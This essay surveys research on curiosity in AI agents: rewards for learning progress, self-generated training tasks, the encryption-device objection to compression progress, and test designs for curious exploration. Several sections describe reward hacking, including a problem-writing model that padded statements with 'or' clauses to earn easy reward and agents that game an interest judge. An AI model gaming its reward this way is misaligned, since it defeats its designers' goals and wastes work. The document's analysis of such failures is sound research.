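In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested whether agents respond to something useful that they weren't looking for. They took three existing sets of tasks and put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench, which has varied command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which has real software bugs, the solution was in a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email through simulated apps, it was available through a command described as returning the complete solution.

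Each agent made ten attempts at every task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it found the solution, followed by the share in which it used it, for example by opening the file.

| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% / 37.1% | 78.6% / 49.9% | 79.7% / 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% / 17.4% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 93.9% / 14.8% |
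| AppWorld | 97.5% / 0.5% | 100.0% / 0.3% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The gap is large but varies by task. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore discovered solutions in most attempts, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned model used the solution in about 63 per cent of the attempts in which they found it.

Suspicion of a trap doesn't seem to explain why the agents left the solutions unused. Another language model read their reasoning in the three turns after each discovery and found no case where they suspected one. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96 per cent of the attempts where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 found it but didn't use it. A more inviting file name didn't help. gpt-oss-120b used the file in 7 per cent of attempts when its name indicated that it solved this specific task and should be read first.

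The agents could follow a solution when someone pointed it out. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 95 per cent of attempts when told to run it, and in 53 per cent when a message asked it, as it found the file, to reflect on what it had seen. More reasoning also raised use, from 11 per cent at the lowest setting to 37 per cent at the highest. All three models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

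Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity, but it differs from the curiosity Schmidhuber's criterion describes. Their test doesn't let an agent choose between learnable patterns, trivial patterns and noise. An agent may open the file only to finish its task, and one that leaves it closed may be more curious, like someone who enjoys a puzzle and doesn't look up the answer. The experiment does show that an observation can enter an agent's context without affecting what it does next. Amayuelas and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents don't improve their predictions from what they observe, but the experiment didn't measure predictions.

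### Rewarding progress within the context

Whether a model with fixed weights can guide a curious agent is partly a mathematical question. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained a network to predict what happens in many related environments and then froze it. They used its predictions to reward a separate network, the policy, which chose the actions. Their proposed reward for an observation is the amount by which it improves the frozen predictor's later predictions:

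$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\left[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'\setminus t})\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the predictor assigns to a later observation $s_{t'}$, $h_{t'}$ is the history before that observation, and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the same history with observation $t$ hidden. The episode ends at step $T$.

Suppose a channel shows either heads every time or tails every time, with equal probability. If the agent watches it twice, the first observation scores 1 bit because it raises the predicted probability of the second outcome from one half to one. Further observations score nothing. If the predictor models a coin as fair, its flips also score nothing, because hiding one flip doesn't change the prediction of any other.

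The reward counts only learning that improves predictions later in the same episode, so in a short episode it can favor an agent that learns less. With ten separate channels of this kind and ten steps, an agent that watches each channel once learns 10 bits but earns no reward, because it never predicts the same channel again. An agent that watches five channels twice each learns only 5 bits but earns a reward of 5. This distortion shrinks in longer episodes, and it matters less when every observation gives information about the same unknown.

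Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that when outcomes depend partly on chance and partly on the current situation, no reward built from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities can equal expected information gain in every environment. For example, the agent earns the reward above for tracking a wandering object even if the predictor has already learned how the object moves, because each sighting helps to predict the next.

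The difficulty disappears when an action's effect doesn't depend on the current situation, as in a series of separate experiments. On average, the reward is then at most the information gain, and it approaches that limit as the episode gets longer. A second reward also becomes possible, based on how much better the predictor predicts an observation after seeing it. Because the predictor can't train on the observation, it takes it into its context and predicts what would happen if the agent repeated the action. On average, this reward is at least as large as the information gain.

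They tested the rewards in three settings of this kind, including the game Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden colour code from feedback on each guess. An agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as one trained directly on the task. In a noisy version, whenever a guess contained one particular colour, the game replaced it with a random colour before giving feedback. The surprise-seeking agent then did worse than random guessing, while both rewards for progress still worked well. The other two settings produced the same pattern when they contained noise.

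So fixed weights don't prevent learning progress from guiding exploration, which is further reason to doubt the argument from the fixed function. But these predictors were small networks trained on the same family of environments that the agent later explored. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general-purpose models often assign less accurate probabilities. They also warn that a predictor trained on random actions becomes less accurate when a good explorer produces unusual histories. The reward is used only to train the policy, so after training the agent explores with the skill it has acquired and no longer needs the reward.

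### When prediction error worked better

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns by writing hypotheses about a text game in which water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed young animals. One language model proposes the hypotheses, and another uses them in its prompt to predict what each action will do. The system keeps new hypotheses mainly when they raise the probability that the second model assigns to recent events. A small separate network chooses the actions and receives the intrinsic reward.

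To measure learning, Levy and colleagues scored the predictions on 168 test events the system never saw. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction throughout the run, and 0 means predictions no better than those made with no hypotheses.

| Reward for choosing actions | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
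| Learning progress, averaged over each type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| None (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learning progress on each event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Prediction error was clearly the best reward, and the simplest reward for progress did worse than acting at random. This was because the predictions changed only when the system accepted a new set of hypotheses, so measured progress was exactly zero between changes. The system accepted about 20 per cent of proposals at first and later only about 2 per cent. Between changes, the action-choosing network had nothing to guide it and mostly collected events in which the agent walked up to an object. Averaging over types of event helped because it spread a rare improvement over many steps, but the researchers had to define the types by hand.

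This result shows that one measure of progress failed in a learner that improves in jumps, not that seeking errors is better in general. The game is deterministic, so it had no noise for an error-seeking agent to get stuck on. The rarer events also had longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so high error happened to coincide with what was worth learning. Levy and colleagues expect this advantage to disappear in more complex environments.

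It is also unclear how much the system understood. When the researchers reworded the game's descriptions, the correct result of growing something was never among the model's three most likely predictions. Many of the hypotheses were little more than copied examples. A tester should therefore reword some test questions, to avoid mistaking memorised phrases for knowledge of a rule.

### Systems that invent their own training tasks

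Other systems do change their weights, and choose what to learn by setting themselves problems. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it must work out a missing part, such as the output. The model learns both roles by reinforcement.

The proposer should set tasks the solver can learn from. To judge this cheaply, the system lets the solver try each task several times and calculates its success rate $s$. The proposer's reward is

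$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the solver attempts each task eight times, a task it always gets right receives no reward, like a trivial pattern, and neither does one it never gets right. The reward is 0.125 for seven successes, 0.5 for four and 0.875 for one. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver can barely do.

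The success rate is a snapshot of what the solver can do now, whereas Schmidhuber's criterion concerns how much it could improve. Suppose a question has four possible answers and someone picked the correct one at random. There is nothing to work out, but a solver that guesses evenly is right a quarter of the time. All eight attempts fail with a probability of $0.75^8$, or about 10 per cent, and the average reward is

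$$0.75 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.65$$

This is almost exactly the highest reward that any task can earn on average. A real problem earns less as the solver masters it, but a supply of new random multiple-choice questions would keep earning 0.65, which recreates the noisy-TV problem.

The system partly protects against noise by running every program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. This check alone would let through a quarter of the programs that choose evenly at random among four answers, since two runs can agree by chance. The system therefore also bans Python's modules for random numbers, time and hashing (scrambling data into a fixed-length code). These checks stop the simplest kinds of noise, but they don't stop a program that scrambles its input with ordinary arithmetic and returns one of four values. Such a program always gives the same output for a given input, but a solver that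 can't follow the arithmetic has to guess.

Changing the preferred success rate doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time lowered final accuracy by 2 per cent. That reward would be highest when the solver picks at random between two answers.

The proposer's reward also added little. Training raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward, the score still reached 45.4. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on self-made tasks rather than from learning which tasks to make.

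Other researchers have tried to measure the value of a task more directly. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a system called SOAR, which trains a copy of the solver on a group of new tasks and rewards the proposer if the copy gets better at a set of reference problems. This measures learning progress itself, but it takes a lot of computation. A reconstruction of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours to run twenty rounds. CompassPlay's own method calculates how training on a task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer if training on the reference problems would change them in a similar direction. It took 95 GPU-hours to run two hundred rounds.

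This method beat the success-rate reward by an average of 1.5 percentage points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics, over three runs of each. A question with a random answer should earn the proposer little reward, since memorising an arbitrary answer seldom helps with anything else. But the researchers choose the reference problems, so the proposer learns to pursue their goal and has no incentive to explore learnable subjects that don't help with those problems.

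### A test with invented rules

A tester can combine these ideas in one experiment. The agent gets five commands with meaningless names. Each command takes a card with six features, such as colour and shape, and returns one of four symbols. Every feature has four options, which makes 4,096 different cards. One command always returns the same symbol, and another returns a new random symbol every time. The other three follow rules based on one, two or three of the features.

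A program draws the rules at random for each run, so they can't have been in the model's training data. That data may have included rules of this kind, but not which features matter in this run or which symbols they produce. Before exploring, the agent predicts the symbol for 100 cards per command, without feedback. Averaged over runs, it should get a quarter right for each command. A clearly higher score would mean information about the rules had leaked.

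The agent then has 300 calls to use freely, with no task or reward. In half of the runs, the tester asks it to learn as much as it can, because the same instruction changed what people chose in Ten and colleagues' monster game. Afterwards, the agent predicts the symbols for cards it has not tried. It should still predict about 25 per cent of the random command's symbols correctly, so that command earns no credit, although a system that rewards success rates would rate it as ideal.

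A tester can copy a language-model agent's context at any point, question the copy and then discard it. The tester can therefore measure what the agent has learned after every twenty calls without influencing what it does next. The copy should have the same tools as the original, because the agent may have kept its results in a file or written a program to analyse them.

Interpreting the scores requires several comparisons. Testing a copy of the agent that makes no calls shows what the model could already guess. Comparing the agent with a copy that receives the results of 300 randomly chosen calls shows how much the agent gained from choosing its own. Copies that spend all their calls on a single command show which rules the model can learn within the budget. Testing the agent after clearing its context but keeping its notes shows what it would retain.

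| Where the calls go | Predictions on new cards | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| To learnable commands, moving on after mastering each | Improve | The agent meets the criterion |
| Evenly to all five | Improve | The agent learns, but its progress doesn't guide its choices |
| Mostly to the constant command | Improve only there | The agent stays with a trivial pattern |
| Mostly to the random command, even late in the run | Improve little | The agent stays with noise |
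| To learnable commands, without moving on | Improve on one, then stop | The agent may be acting out of habit |

The tester should shuffle the names and order of the commands in every run, because a model may simply favour the first one listed. Tests of language-model agents also need controls for novelty and other rival motives. With 100 questions per command, chance alone typically shifts a score near 25 per cent by about 4 points, so confirming a small gain takes many runs.

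The budget should cover thinking as well as calls, since an agent that reasons at length after every result may find a rule that a quicker one misses. *Artificial Agency Program* proposes a similar arrangement for a pretrained model exploring a grid with hidden information, where everything the model reads and writes counts against its budget. The agent then has to decide whether a difficult rule is worth the effort, and a tester can see when it gives up.

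## When an agent games the measure or learns worthless patterns

An agent can pass all of these tests and still learn nothing that anyone would want to know. Schmidhuber's criterion is whether the agent can still learn a pattern, not whether the pattern is worth learning. That does little harm when a tester has built all the patterns, but an agent that can make its own could meet the criterion indefinitely with worthless ones.

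### The encryption device

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected during the questions. He later described the exchange in a talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber had proposed "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the one goal that programmers need to give an AI, since science and art both help to compress what we observe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could do far better at this goal by building a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

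The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone who doesn't have the key to decrypt it. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a version in which the device generates its keys at random and the original streams are highly regular. If the agent knew the key in advance, it would gain nothing when the key appeared.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Until the agent sees the key, it has to store the stream digit by digit, which takes about a million bits. Then the device displays the key. The old compressor needs 1,000,256 bits for the stream and the key together. The new one stores the key and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with it. If the agent already has a program for the cipher, that instruction might take 50 bits, for a total of 306. The agent's reward is the saving of about 999,950 bits.

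The device then picks a new key, and the agent can earn the same reward again. The only reusable knowledge the agent gains is how the cipher works, which it learns once.

Hardly any other source of data could give the agent more reward than the device. A sensible compressor never needs much more than one bit for each binary digit, so it can't save much more than a million bits on a million digits. With every key, the device allows over 99.9 per cent of that saving. The view from an ordinary camera allows less, because much of it is predictable from the start and much of the rest is noise that never becomes compressible.

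### Why the agent passes

At each step, the agent at the device does what a curious agent should do. The agent can't predict a new stream, so the stream isn't trivial. A short program produces the stream, and the agent will soon have the information it needs to run that program, so the stream isn't noise either. Once the key appears, the stream becomes trivial and the agent moves on to the next one. In this respect the device resembles Schmidhuber's red boxes, each of which contains a new pattern the agent can easily learn.

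If a tester measures improvement on fresh observations, the result depends on where those observations come from. If the stream continues after the key appears, the agent can predict the rest of it perfectly, which is real progress. If the fresh observations come from streams with new keys, the agent has made no progress since it learned the cipher. The tester could count only progress that carries over to new keys, but by the same rule, progress on the red boxes wouldn't count if their patterns had nothing in common.

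### A description of curiosity or a goal for an AI

Schmidhuber's criterion can support the claim that it describes how a curious agent behaves, and the separate claim that an AI with compression progress as its only goal would behave well.

Yudkowsky's objection refutes the claim about the goal. An AI that cared only about compression progress would have reason to build as many encryption devices as it could, and no reason to do science once the devices yielded more progress. *unforeseen maximum* uses the exchange to illustrate a general mistake. A designer thinks of good things a goal would encourage, such as science and art, and overlooks a strange option that satisfies the goal better. The AI may find that option because it searches more widely than the designer did.

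It is less clear whether Schmidhuber made this claim. *unforeseen maximum* reports that he proposed the "best and most moral utility function for an AI", but that is its paraphrase. The New Atlantis's live report of the talk (2009) describes his examples of the dark room, music and caricature, but mentions no such proposal. In the 2008 paper that sets out the theory, Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems given from outside. The agent's total reward in that paper combines a curiosity reward with an external one, for example by adding them.

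Adding the curiosity reward to the task reward doesn't remove the problem. If a task earns the agent 100 points and the device earns it 999,950, the agent will neglect the task. A designer would have to give the curiosity reward a small weight or a cap, and Schmidhuber's general formula allows either.

The claim about curious behaviour is easier to defend. An agent at the device still chooses what it can learn over trivial patterns and noise, which is all the criterion requires. But most people would hesitate to call it curious after the thousandth key, which is a problem for Schmidhuber's broader claim that compression progress explains what people find interesting.

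### Replies from Schmidhuber's theory

Schmidhuber's paper predates the exchange, but parts of it could serve as replies. An agent that gets bored with data that takes too much effort to compress would not try to break the cipher by guessing keys. But this boredom would give it no reason to leave the device, because the device supplies the key, which makes the data easy to compress.

His rule that the old and new compressors must describe the same history doesn't stop the encryption device either, because the stream is already part of the history when the key arrives.

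The device depends on this rule. The agent isn't penalized when the stream adds a million bits to its description, but it is rewarded when the key removes them. If the agent were also penalized for the increase, every round would leave it about 306 bits worse off. But it would also be penalized for every other new observation, and its best strategy would be to sit in the dark room.

The most interesting reply concerns computation. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk that is similar to Yudkowsky's. An agent sees a long pseudorandom sequence, then looks up the seed that produced it. The agent can make its compression progress as large as it likes by choosing a longer sequence, yet most people would find the result very uninteresting.

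Looks points out that the objection disappears if only the length of the program counts. The agent can then describe the stream briefly without knowing the key. For the million encrypted zeros, it could store the first 300 digits and instructions to try every key until one reproduces them, then use that key to print the rest. This description is about as short as one that contains the key, so the agent earns almost no reward when the key is revealed.

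However, trying every key could take $2^{256}$ attempts. Schmidhuber's measure that counts running time adds one bit each time the running time doubles, so the search adds about 256 bits to the total. Revealing the key would then save roughly 300 bits instead of nearly a million. For a much longer sequence, Looks obtains an even smaller saving.

These replies work only for an agent that could carry out the search. A real agent can't make $2^{256}$ attempts, so it has to store the whole stream until the key arrives, and then saves nearly the full million bits. Looks notes that Schmidhuber's principle is meant for these limited agents. The limits that make curiosity useful to an agent also let it gain from the device.

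People have such limits too, yet they would soon tire of the game. Many people enjoy decoding a short message in a simple cipher, but few would keep going if every message turned out to be a row of the letter A. A defender could say that the key saves a person nothing in the original game, because people never store a million random digits and couldn't decrypt them mentally, but that objection doesn't apply to short messages in a simple cipher.

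### Pointless truths

Philosophers have long asked whether every truth is worth knowing. A common example of a pointless truth is the number of grains of sand on a beach. Some would say that knowing this number has a little value, but that the time needed to count them would be better spent on something else. Others would say it has no value unless it answers a question that matters or helps to explain something else.

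Compression progress sensibly gives almost no reward for learning the number in the sand example, because that number doesn't shorten the description of anything else the agent has observed. The key to an encrypted stream is just as arbitrary, but it explains a million observations. Learning it is still pointless because nobody has any use for those observations. The criterion will therefore steer an agent away from facts that explain nothing, but it won't stop the agent from learning facts whose only use is to explain worthless observations.

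Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. The agent would get no credit for progress on the pseudorandom sequence but some for progress on faces or the contents of books. He considers this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. It would stop the agent from using the device to gain credit, if someone can assign the weights.

That is difficult because the value of knowledge often becomes clear only later. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries with little practical use in mind, and widely used encryption methods now depend on them. A judge who had given prime numbers zero weight would have made a serious mistake.

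### Worthless problems in practice

Systems that set their own training problems already show a milder form of this behaviour. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible and another to write practice problems for it. A program checked every proof, so no false proof could pass as correct.

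In one version, the problem-writing model saw an unsolved target theorem and received a reward for writing related problems that the solver could prove, but only with difficulty. It eventually learned to earn this reward easily by writing long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". Such statements rose to more than 80 per cent of its problems, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more solvable problems to train on, but this didn't help it prove more of the targets.

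Bailey and colleagues then added a third model to judge whether each problem was clearly stated and relevant to its target. With the judge, the problems stayed about as long and complex as the targets. The estimated share of targets that the system would eventually solve rose from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. The gain is small, since the estimate can vary by about one percentage point with the choice of data.

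A version with no judge and no target theorems to imitate gives stronger evidence. It produced many difficult but solvable problems, yet the solver did no better than one trained on the targets alone, so those problems were learnable but worthless, at least for this purpose.

These experiments based the reward on the solver's success rate, so they don't test a reward for learning progress. But they show that a model can drift towards worthless problems even when nobody has designed a trap for it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that a model with enough freedom to set problems can earn its highest reward in ways that harm the solver.

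### Adding a judge of what is interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) propose using a language model to judge which tasks are worth learning, because language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about what is interesting or boring. They argue that a reward for learning progress can trap an agent in endless variations of one task, such as arranging silverware in slightly different ways. In their view, every attempt to define "interesting" with a formula has produced behaviour that satisfies the formula without being interesting.

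One experiment used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game *Minecraft*. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. One agent practised tasks at random. A second favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing. A third did the same, but practised a task far less often if the language model GPT-3 classified it as boring.

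The table shows typical results from ten runs. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the judge | 14 | 82 | 78% |

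The agent with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them. The skills it gained from the interesting tasks probably carried over. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned eight tasks with GPT-4 as the judge, four with learning progress alone and one when it picked tasks at random.

These are large improvements, but part of the problem was how Zhang and colleagues measured progress. They tracked every task separately, so an agent that could collect two pieces of wood seemed to make new progress when it learned to collect three. A good measure of compression progress would count this as very little, because the agent could describe the new task as a small change to the old one. Many of the boring tasks were therefore close to trivial by Schmidhuber's criterion, and with a better measure the agent might have avoided them without a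 judge.

The experiment also doesn't show that the judge can generally recognise what is worth learning. The researchers decided which tasks were interesting, and the language model's judgments largely matched theirs.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extends the method so that language models invent the tasks. One model tries to propose an interesting new task for a simulated robot, and another writes the program for the simulated world and the reward. The system later checks interest again by comparing the result with the most similar earlier tasks, and discards it if it adds too little. Faldor and colleagues include this later check partly because language models are often better at judging ideas than at producing good ones.

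#### Does human interest suit a machine?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach works in practice but doubt that it will keep working. They say a language model that judges interest is in effect predicting what a person would want to learn next. A machine has different knowledge and learns differently, so it may make progress on something that would teach a person nothing, or the reverse. The language model also has no special knowledge of what the machine is about to understand. Its judgments may be least reliable in subjects that people haven't explored, where an independent learner could discover the most. In the January version of their paper, they call instead for models that can assess their own potential for insight.

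This is a good objection to letting a language model decide what a machine can learn. It applies to some extent to *OMNI-EPIC*, where the model that proposes tasks has to predict which ones are learnable. It applies less to the Crafter experiment, which measured learnability from the agent's own success rate and used the judge only to select what was worth practising.

Better self-assessment wouldn't solve the problem of the encryption device either. An agent that understood its own learning perfectly would correctly predict a million bits of progress from the next key, so it would still need some other reason to leave the device.

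An agent rewarded for impressing a judge may also learn to game the judge by producing tasks that only sound interesting. In the theorem-proving experiments, the judge's scores stayed high and the problems did not degenerate, but Bailey and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions after looking through many bad problems. They expect that a fixed judge won't be enough for the hardest theorems.

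### What to add to a pass

A tester should check whether an agent that passes has learned anything it can use elsewhere. The tester should give the agent a set of related tasks before and after it explores, and keep them hidden while it explores. A tester can follow the example of the programming experiments in *CompassPlay*, where the instructions given to the model that writes new tasks leave out the reference problems. An agent that has worked through a thousand keys should do no better on the related tasks than one that has seen just enough keys to learn the cipher.

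The tester can also offer the agent a harmless version of the encryption device. In the test with invented rules, a sixth command could print a long scrambled stream and reveal the key at the end, using a new key each time. Two of the other commands could share some of their rules, so that learning one makes the other easier to learn. An agent that keeps returning to the sixth command meets the criterion, but its choices show that it doesn't favour knowledge that helps it learn other things. The tester should record whether the agent found its patterns in the environment or made them itself, since an agent that makes its own can keep making progress without learning anything about the world.

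Usefulness on a chosen set of tasks is only one standard of worth, since a fact can be worth knowing without being useful. For a broader judgement, the tester can ask people to rate what each agent learned, without telling them which agent produced which results. The tester should tell the raters what the knowledge is for and report their ratings separately from the pass, because someone with a different purpose may rate the same knowledge differently.
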